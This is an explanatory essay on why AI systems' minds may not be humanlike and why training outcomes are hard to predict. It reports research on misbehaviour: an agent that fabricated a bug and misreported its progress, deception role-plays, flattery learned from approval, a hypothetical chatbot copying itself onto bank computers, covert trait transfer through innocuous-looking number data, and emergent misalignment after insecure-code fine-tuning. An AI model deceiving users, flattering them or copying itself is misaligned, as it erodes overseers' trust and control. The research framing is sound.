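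The argument's first premise is that good prediction rarely works by re-enacting the thing it predicts. Someone reasoning about an uncertain event usually considers several possibilities, while a re-enactment follows only one. The second premise, from Yudkowsky, is that people can re-enact each other only because their brains are alike. A network starts with random weights, so it has no anger of its own to use as a model of a drinker's anger.

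The argument therefore assumes that a mind can predict minds quite unlike it, and language models' success at predicting people supports this. Yudkowsky and Soares foresee trouble for human observers, because someone who empathises with a chatbot is modelling the character it presents, which they call a mask. They expect whatever is behind the mask to be not very human.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about computer programs. A programmer can often work out what a short program will print without translating it into machine code and carrying out each instruction. The post also imagines aliens training a language model on their own internet. That model might think like the aliens, or it might predict their text with much the same methods that our models use on human text. If the methods were the same, the training text would determine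 whom a model can predict but not how it works.

### What the example leaves out

Drunkenness suits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because it impairs thinking, so training would remove it. But much of what goes into human writing helps people think. Suppose the drinkers spend the evening working out how to split the bill. To predict their totals, the actress would have to learn to add, and whoever was adjusting her brain would keep any change that helped. Training on human text could likewise give a model some of the abilities behind that text without the drunkenness, and perhaps without the anger.

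Unlike a network with random weights, the actress also had a mind of her own before she entered the bar. There is therefore less reason to assume that a separate performer exists behind the network's performance. The network still might not become humanlike, because training could also produce unfamiliar mechanisms that give the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could have humanlike mental states, but say that anyone who expects the actress to come to resemble her role needs further arguments.

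One possible argument that training on human data makes an AI system's mind like ours is that these systems make humanlike mistakes. The LessWrong post gives an older OpenAI model a record of a computer session in which someone sets *a* to 3 and the computer then reports that *a* is 4. The model has to predict what the computer will report next, which has no clear right answer. The post attributes the resemblance between human and machine guesses on such tasks to similar levels of skill and to the lack of a right answer, since there are many ways to be wrong. A commenter replied that the model is doing what people do when they make snap judgements, and suggested giving a person and an untrained network the same artificial sequence, as sounds for the person and tokens for the network, and checking whether the same parts of its continuation surprise them both. If they did, human text couldn't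 explain the similarity, because neither would have seen any during the test, though the person would still have a lifetime of other experience.

### Do different networks represent the world in the same way?

Researchers can also look for similarities inside the systems. A network turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Lists from two networks aren't directly comparable, but researchers can check whether the same items are close together in both. Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 photographs, and researchers find the ten nearest to each photograph in each network. If six of the ten match on average, the overlap is 60%, compared with about 1% by chance.

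In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are growing more alike in how they represent things, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces the data. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two of the reasons offered for this convergence. Gradient descent may favour simple representations, and a network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations than a network that does only one.

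Later tests support a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of networks distort measures of their overall similarity. Correcting for this removed most of the overall convergence, but networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement, both among neighbours and across all items, weakened under stricter standards for counting it. Researchers also disagree about what the representations are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

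Some researchers extend the comparison to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that networks are converging on, models should match brain activity more closely as they grow and improve. A commenter on the LessWrong post listed more than a dozen papers comparing language models with brain recordings. They also cited unpublished work in which larger models predicted brain activity better, in some regions almost as well as noise in the recordings allows. The post's writer replied that these papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole, and that similar structure doesn't imply similar function.

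If a model and a person have similar representations, the person can probably guess which things the model will treat alike. A chatbot's owner, for example, could expect it to handle a gas bill much as it handles an electricity bill. But she couldn't tell from this whether it will pay them out of her savings, because similar representations don't imply similar goals. If Huh and colleagues are right about why networks' representations converge, human data isn't essential, and a model that aliens had trained on a record of the same world should develop similar representations too.

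### A workspace inside a language model

Similar organisation would be a deeper likeness, closer to what cognitive scientists mean by a shared architecture. Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processors working at the same time and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. The brain also controls breathing and posture, but most of that processing never becomes accessible. "Conscious" here refers to what the information can be used for, not whether having it feels like anything.

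Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with information that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the network's activity would alter its activity at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They then averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

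*J* = average of (change in final activity / slight change in activity at this layer)

The network normally turns its final activity into a score for every token. The researchers applied the same step to *J* times the activity at an earlier layer, and got a list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these words can describe.

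Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

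The J-space matters for some tasks and not others. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space words at each position, over enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Performance in mathematics fell much less if the model could write out its working, as it might for a person allowed to use paper.

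*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments from outside experts whom Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, see many close parallels between the brain and language models but also list differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a language model sends information through its layers once for each token, and the closest it comes to a loop is reading its own earlier output. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space holds about 25 words, which seem to express only about six coherent ideas.

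Patrick Butlin and three colleagues are more cautious. They find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report. They are not convinced that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and all the contents affect the rest of the system through shared mechanisms. A full global workspace would also need specialised modules and a way to send the same information to all of them, and the research puts little emphasis on either.

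Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they aren't limited to Anthropic's models. He takes no strong position on the comparison with brains. He expected to find some sort of working memory, because a model that answers a two-step question in one run has to store the intermediate result somewhere. If many parts of the network use that result, sharing a format is efficient.

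Nanda's explanation doesn't mention human text. Dehaene and Naccache likewise suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible reasoning. If so, the similarity to human brains comes mainly from the tasks that both systems perform. An observer could use this similarity to predict that a three-step problem will be harder for a model than a one-step problem, but she could expect that without knowing anything about her own mind.

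Some of the findings look more distinctively human. Telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one, and Claude showed a similar effect. When it was told to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in its J-space more often than when it was given no instruction. But mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as asking Claude to concentrate on it, so the cause may be simpler than failed self-control.

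### The assistant as a character

Another way to predict a chatbot is to treat it as a character drawn from human text. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist, describes what chatbots do as role play, and Anthropic's 2026 work on persona selection developed a related view. Human writing contains many characters, and a model that learns to continue that writing must be able to continue any character's words. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the usual speaker. To predict the chatbot with the bank account, its owner could ask what a conscientious bookkeeper in a novel would do. She would still be empathizing, but with the bookkeeper rather than the network that produces the bookkeeper's words.

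Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this account. It found that a model represents an emotion in the same internal directions whether the emotion belongs to the user, someone in a story or the assistant. But their own comparison suggests that later training gives the assistant's perspective a special role. They gave the same message to Claude and to an earlier version that had only been pre-trained. In it, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While Claude was still reading the user's words, its J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", whereas the earlier version's contained "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point.

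The assistant's viewpoint also seems to persist when Claude plays someone else. Gurnee and colleagues told it to play one of 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in its J-space just before it replied in character, but not when it replied as its usual self, and they never ranked highly in the earlier version. An actress who remembers that she is acting might show something similar, but the assistant playing the demon is itself supposed to be a role.

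The earlier version's J-space did not favour any one point of view. This is weak evidence against the idea that a performer with its own outlook existed before developers added the assistant. The method finds only what a model could put into words, mostly in single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how a self independent of every character would appear in the J-space.

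Researchers tested whether changing what an AI assistant would say changes what it does. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. Then they tested it without interruptions. In 27 test cases, Haiku was put in the position of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had altered the code to make one up, and it had to summarise the agent's progress. On a dishonesty scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. The score rose to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the trained model's internal representations of words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in the J-space.

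This is good evidence that the character affects a chatbot's behaviour as well as its style of speech. If an owner knows what principles a chatbot would express on reflection, she has some basis for predicting what it will do when nobody asks. However, the result came from one small model, whose training deliberately connected the two. In a second test, using 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing the words raised it only to 0.23. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend, so an observer can't assume that a model still has the character it had last month.

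### When the character and the mechanism give different predictions

An AI system can be humanlike in character and unlike us in mechanism, just as a novelist can create a convincing detective on a typewriter that works nothing like a detective's mind. But a chatbot's mechanism, unlike a typewriter, also determines what the character does next, so its peculiarities can affect the character's behaviour. In a LessWrong comment on Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits*, a reader argued that a general warning against assuming aliens are like us is of little use, and that it would help more to know when people are likely to make that mistake.

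A language model's memory differs from a person's. A human bookkeeper who has read 300 invoices will have forgotten most of the first one, but a language model can retrieve information from any earlier part of the text it is working on. A business owner who judges the model by her own memory will therefore underestimate what it can recall during a conversation. She may also overestimate what it will remember afterwards. A bookkeeper whose employer tells him off on Monday for emptying the savings account will remember it on Tuesday. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation doesn't change a model's long-term connections. Telling off a chatbot will therefore have no effect on the next conversation unless software saves a note and shows it to the chatbot.

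A model's account of its own methods can also mislead. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. The description is probably what a human character would say, so an observer could predict it by empathy. But an observer who believed it might look for the errors people make when they forget to carry a digit, and the model's errors could be elsewhere. Dehaene and Naccache note that people misdescribe their own thinking too. But an observer predicting another person may be prone to the same errors as that person, even if neither of them can explain why.

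The clearest divergence came when Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of Claude's answer. They first asked Claude to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Later they asked again, but started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, much as one might expect from a person who noticed she had said the wrong thing. Yet Claude argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases, and never for the one it had preferred. When they instead started its reply with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person making it, Claude argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

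An observer who imagined herself in Claude's position would probably predict the corrections and miss the 88%. No one has ever had to finish a sentence someone else started as if she had written it all herself, so neither human experience nor most human writing is much of a guide. A model always continues from the text in front of it, whoever wrote that text. This alone doesn't predict the 88%, since Claude also continued from the factual errors and usually corrected them, but it is a reason to test such cases before relying on the character.

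For familiar requests, treating the assistant as a character is a reasonable way to start predicting its behaviour, because developers train it on many similar requests and human writing describes how helpful people respond to them. But the character differs from the person predicting it, and the people who mispredicted GPT-4o's choices would probably have learned more from watching that model than from imagining what they would choose themselves.

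In situations far from a model's training, the character account often fails to give a single prediction. Suppose the chatbot discovers it can copy itself onto the bank's computers. A model has read stories about AI as loyal servants, rebels and machines that follow instructions to absurd lengths. The bookkeeper's honesty might carry over to the new situation, as a person's usually would, or it might depend on features of ordinary requests that are now missing. Similar representations and a shared workspace suggest that the chatbot could understand the opportunity and reason about it. But the owner can't predict from these, or from imagining what she would do, whether the chatbot will copy itself.

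## Why can builders understand training and still not know what it will produce?

The engineers who trained a chatbot know far more about it than its users do. They wrote the training program, chose the data and can read every weight. Long before anyone could build such a system, Alan Turing suspected that this knowledge might not be enough to predict its behaviour fully. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed educating a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind by hand. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

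Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if fixed rules determine how it reacts to everything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while ordinary laws change. In a modern AI system, the training program stays the same while the weights change, so someone can understand the program fully without knowing what the weights will be.

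### A short program with a long result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, as Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Students learn to understand those lines in a course. Anyone can inspect the trained network's millions of weights, but nobody can explain how they let it distinguish a cat from a dog.

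Lillicrap and Kording argue that builders can understand a learning rule without knowing what it will produce because the rule doesn't contain the information the system learns. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. A system has to get such facts from the world and store them, and there may be no shorter way to describe them than a long list.

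Their other example compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. It has perhaps 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably likely games, and any handful of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's results. People have long tried to condense Go into instructional books, without much success. Researchers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand.

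Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a compact description of a trained network. Even if nobody does, some of its behaviour will be predictable. We can predict that a Go program no one can summarise will beat a beginner, just as Yudkowsky could expect Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare trained networks with an older kind of program. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check that four colours were enough for each of 1,834 maps. The program ran for over a month, and nobody could have gone through all its steps by hand. But Appel and Haken could have said, in principle, which map it was working on at any moment and how it was testing that map. A mathematician could instead train a network on maps whose answers she knows, and it might never make a mistake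 on new ones. She could explain exactly how she had trained it, but not how it classified a map. She would have to rely on its record, which is most informative about maps like those she has already tested.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Before training, builders face another problem, which is that their data may fit many different rules. Suppose developers train a small network to decide whether to pay an invoice. It receives five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the owner has approved the invoice and whether she has paid this supplier before. There are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible combinations, and the developers label 20 of them with the right decision. Each of the other 12 could go either way, so the number of rules that fit every label is

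2<sup>32 − 20</sup> = 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096

The 20 examples might not include an approved invoice from a new supplier. One network might then learn to pay whatever the owner approves, and another to pay approved invoices only from suppliers she has used before. Both would get all 20 examples right, but only the first would pay an approved invoice from a new plumber.

Turing made a related point about teaching. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Twenty yes-or-no labels can halve the number of possible rules at most 20 times. Developers of large models use far more data, but the number of possible inputs grows much faster. Fifty yes-or-no facts about each invoice allow over a million billion combinations.

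*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the same ambiguity affects chatbots. It says training data don't clearly distinguish doing what helps people from doing what makes them say they were helped. It cites chatbots' habit of flattering users as a sign that training has favoured the second.

Training can't be picking at random from all the rules that fit the data, because real networks often do much better than chance on new examples. A rule picked at random from the 4,096 would get only six of the 12 unlabelled invoices right on average, and only 79 of the rules, about 2%, would get ten or more right. Some writers nevertheless argue that training will probably produce a bad rule because most of the rules that fit are bad. In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that, by the same argument, networks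 couldn't generalise at all.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count settings of the weights instead of rules. Many settings can produce the same rule, and simple rules may have more settings than complicated ones, which would explain why networks generalise. This keeps the method viable but makes it hard to apply, because nobody knows how to count the settings that would make a large model helpful, or those that would make it merely pleasing.

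There is independent evidence that training favours simple rules. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe an analysis that Andrew Saxe and colleagues published in 2014 of networks simple enough to solve exactly. In the smallest version, an input passes through two weights, *a* and *b*, so the network multiplies it by *ab*. Suppose the right multiplier is *s*, the loss is half the squared error, and the weights start equal and very small. If the steps are tiny, the product *u* = *ab* changes at the rate

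2*u*(*s* − *u*)

It grows slowly at first because *u* is small, then speeds up, and then levels off as it approaches *s*. Suppose a network has two such pairs of weights, one for a strong pattern in the data (*s* = 4) and one for a weak pattern (*s* = 1). If both products start at 0.001 and the step size is 0.001, the network has half-learned the strong pattern after about 1,040 steps and the weak one after about 3,450. After 2,000 steps, it has learned nearly all of the strong pattern and about 5% of the weak one. Anyone who knows the strengths can work this out without training the network.

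Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. That makes some of the 4,096 rules much more likely than others, but the developers still can't tell from this which one they will get. "Pay whatever the owner approves" is the shorter rule in English, but what is simple for a network depends on its layout and on what it has already learned, and a model trained on human writing has been trained on many examples of both help and flattery. Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer that training will probably find a bad rule just because most of the rules that fit are bad, but the labels still don't determine the rule.

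### Small changes to the training process

Even with a preference for simple rules, training can turn out differently when builders make a seemingly minor change. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) examines why even designers with full access to the training process don't understand how a network's weights develop. It attributes this lack of understanding, which it calls learning opacity, to features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

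One of these is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl give the example of a formula that biologists use to model the size of a population, *x*, as a fraction of its maximum:

next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 ten generations later, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. An observer who knows the exact formula but measures the starting population slightly wrong will make a useless forecast.

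Builders of a network don't have this problem, since they can record the exact weights it starts with. But they usually can't tell what a given way of choosing those weights will lead to without running the training. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task when its random starting weights came from one bell curve, but failed to learn when they came from another that differed in only one parameter. In another experiment, a similar change altered errors on new examples by up to 12%.

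Training also involves feedback between weights. In the two-weight network, the size of each step for *a* depends on *b*, and vice versa. In a large network, the next change to any weight can depend on all the others. Researchers can find a formula for the result with two weights, but they rarely can for a large network, so they run experiments and generalise from those.

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported training the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same examples and the same pre-trained model. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small layer added for the task. On new sentences similar to the training examples, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts.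 For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs that swapped the subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

The developers would not have detected this difference with the usual test. The examples didn't determine how to treat such sentences, so the treatment depended on the random numbers used in each run. The size of the spread is specific to BERT, since much larger models may vary less or in other ways. But the experiment shows that models can score consistently on familiar cases and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

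The training data can matter in ways that are equally hard to foresee. Stein and Raidl describe a shape-classifying network whose accuracy depended on whether it saw easy examples, such as squares and circles, before more varied ones, and on when the switch came. In another study, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that a person couldn't see the change. The trained network then reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had designed the alteration to have an effect, so an accidental change would probably do much less, but someone who checks the training images by eye can't rule out such an effect.

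Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because a network insensitive to its data couldn't learn. Their examples don't support a conclusion this strong, since a process can be unpredictable in its details but quite predictable overall, as BERT's steady scores on ordinary sentences show.

### Traits that readers can't find in the data

A builder might read samples of the training data to see what a model will learn. This would not have helped in the experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 on what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained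 a student, another copy that had never received the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Students trained this way can become much more likely to name cats as their favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) classes this as one form of covert influence, in which a student picks up a teacher's bias from data where human readers and AI judges find little or no trace of it. The bias also spreads well beyond the training task. For example, a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards owls mentions owls when answering everyday questions.

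Cloud and colleagues' explanation relied on teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights then shift slightly, by a list of amounts *d*. For an input *x*, let *g* be the list of how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g* · *d*, which means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in proportion to *g* × (*g* · *d*). To see how far that takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply by *d* in the same way:

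(*g* · *d*) × (*g* · *d*) = (*g* · *d*)²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is, even if *x* is a list of numbers unrelated to cats. The weights that produce numbers also help to answer questions about animals, so the student can acquire the preference too. If the student had started with unrelated weights, the weight in any given position would have a different function, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be essential.

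Later experiments count against that. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that didn't share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. When two models swapped the roles of teacher and student, transfer was sometimes stronger in one direction. Shared starting weights help explain transfer between identical models, but a developer can't rule out transfer just by choosing a different model as the student.

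Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, the method used to train Centaur, which keeps the original model fixed and adds a small set of new weights. The effect was usually strongest with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the opening instructions. Before training, their Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of replies. They then trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". After training, it named wolves in 97.9% of replies under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% under one that began "You are Qwen". A developer who tested it only under the second instruction would have concluded that training had made it less likely to name wolves.

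Changing the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers also affected the result much more than changing the seed used to train the student. So two sets of meaningless-looking numbers from the same teacher can affect a student quite differently.

The two teams disagree about whether LoRA is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that it isn't, but used models that had only been pre-trained. Nief and colleagues used chat models, so both results may be right for the models they tested. Either way, a builder can't reliably tell what a model will learn from a data set just by reading it. The builder also needs to know which model produced the data and what instructions that model had.

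### Squirrels, sweets and ice cream

Turing compared educating a machine to evolution. In his comparison, the structure of the child machine was the hereditary material, changes to it were mutations, and the experimenter's judgement was natural selection. He expected the experimenter to work faster than nature, because someone who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

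In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier lesson from the same comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever led to surviving offspring, and it produced animals that want other things. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before they had brains that could plan for it, so selection favoured an urge to hide nuts, which a squirrel can follow without knowing that winter is coming. Humans similarly acquired a taste for sugar when sweet foods were nourishing, and now eat sweets that are bad for them. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

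Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent keeps whatever mechanism most easily improves the behaviour developers are measuring. Developers then know what they rewarded, but not what the system will pursue when circumstances change.

Pope rejects the analogy because evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution changes genes, which set up a person's ability to learn and determine what her brain finds rewarding. She then learns habits and values during her life. Gradient descent changes the weights, which store what the system has learned. In Pope's view, genes are more like the training program than like the weights.

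Pope also argues that modern people learned to want ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, which makes them more like a new AI system trained on new data than an ancestral mind placed in an unfamiliar world. An AI system that meets new situations after training keeps the same weights, so Pope expects its behaviour to change less than the difference between ancient and modern people suggests. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it, whereas a language model learns about human values from its training text. Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because the reward often comes from another learned model whose details nobody fully knows.

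The single example of evolution is enough to show that a process can select strongly for one result and still produce minds that want something else. Pope's objections don't change that, but they are good reasons not to use evolution to estimate how often gradient descent will do the same, or how far a system's goals will be from what its developers intended.

His own argument has a gap too. Not rewarding bad actions works only if developers can recognise them, and people who rated chatbots' answers often liked flattering ones. A model that has learned the concept of human values has also learned the concept of human approval, and having both doesn't determine which one its behaviour will follow. This is the same problem as with the invoices, and it doesn't depend on the squirrel example.

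An observer who knew only that evolution favours reproduction could hardly have predicted ice cream. One who also knew that human brains reward people for eating sugar and fat might have guessed that people would invent something like it. Similarly, an observer could better predict an AI system's behaviour by learning which mechanisms training had produced, as well as what it had rewarded.

### Could a theory of training close the gap?

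Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of training is already emerging. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can record every weight at every step and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Simon and colleagues expect this theory, which they call learning mechanics, to predict mostly overall quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

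One of their examples concerns the step size in gradient descent. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is ½*cw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from the best value and *c* measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is *cw*, so each step multiplies *w* by

1 − step size × *c*

With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the best value but halves the weight's distance from it. With a curvature of 300, the multiplier is −2, so each step overshoots and doubles the distance. The boundary between shrinking and growing distances is a curvature of 2 divided by the step size, or 200.

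In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about this boundary and stays there. By the simple calculation, training should have been close to becoming unstable, yet the loss kept going down. Stein and Raidl list this among the surprises that make learning opaque. But by 2022, other researchers had worked out that the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues published equations that closely match the path the weights take in realistic networks. At least one source of learning opacity was therefore reducible.

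Theory has also reduced the guesswork in choosing starting weights. Simon and colleagues describe how scaling a network's output up or down affects what it learns. When the scale is large, the weights hardly change, and the network roughly keeps its initial internal features. A small scale forces the weights to change more, so the network develops new features suited to the data. Related work lets engineers choose settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

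Training also has regularities that nobody has fully explained. A model's average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and weights, and they have based some successful forecasts on this curve. But nobody can yet predict from theory how steep the curve will be for realistic systems.

Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with gases for brains. A few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and keep traces of past events only briefly. Each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of events as far back as the animal's birth. The objection seems to apply to a trained network too, if its weights store millions of particular facts. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory shouldn't try to describe everything, and compare one that did to a map as large as the world.

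Such a theory might predict the chatbot's average error on bookkeeping questions. Whether the chatbot will empty its owner's savings to pay a debt could be harder to predict, because that may depend on a distinction its training data barely covered. The theory could help there if it predicted which of several rules training would favour, as the equation for two weights predicts which of two patterns a network learns first, but nobody has an equation like that for a large language model.

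A theory that predicts what training will produce may be easiest to find for the later stages. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that when developers fine-tune a language model, its output changes almost in proportion to the changes in its weights. When the relationship is exactly proportional, researchers can already predict a network's average error on new examples for some kinds of task. Turing remarked that a teacher may not know what is happening inside a machine pupil but can still partly predict its behaviour. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose basic design was well tried.

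## What can builders forecast, and what has surprised them?

Developers can make forecasts without a theory of training. They train several small models, see how the results change with scale, and extrapolate to a model they haven't built yet. This works best for the loss. As Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point out, pre-training loss falls reliably as developers add weights, data and computing power. A common formula for this, called a scaling law, is

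loss = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

where *C* is the computing power that goes into training. *E* is a floor that the loss can't go below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from their small models.

In an invented example, three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and end with losses of 3.70, 3.11 and 2.70. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 1.70. They are 2.00, 1.41 and 1.00 above the floor, so each tenfold increase in computing power divides the excess by about 1.41. Two more tenfold increases should halve the excess again, to 0.50, so the developers can predict a loss of 2.20 for a model that uses 10,000 units, a hundred times more than any they have trained. The typical probability given to the right token would rise from about 7% for the 100-unit model to about 11% for the new one.

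### From loss to abilities

Builders can't tell from a loss of 2.20 whether a model can keep accounts. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance improves smoothly enough to extrapolate from the loss. It did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, larger models did worse, or performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

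Some of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete 11% of the calculations. At 90% it will complete 35%, and at 99% it will complete 90%. Steady progress on the individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better scoring method removes some but not all of this irregularity.

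Trends also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one team found that performance went up and down as the loss fell, while another found a clean curve. The teams had used some of the same training text, but one offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also found that which training text seemed better for a reading task could depend on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may improve on it.

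Forecasts are more accurate when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and layout. For this kind of prediction, shared training text therefore seems to matter more than shared architecture in the engineers' sense.

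### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers expect fine-tuning a model on a narrow task to change how it does that task and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When they asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want.

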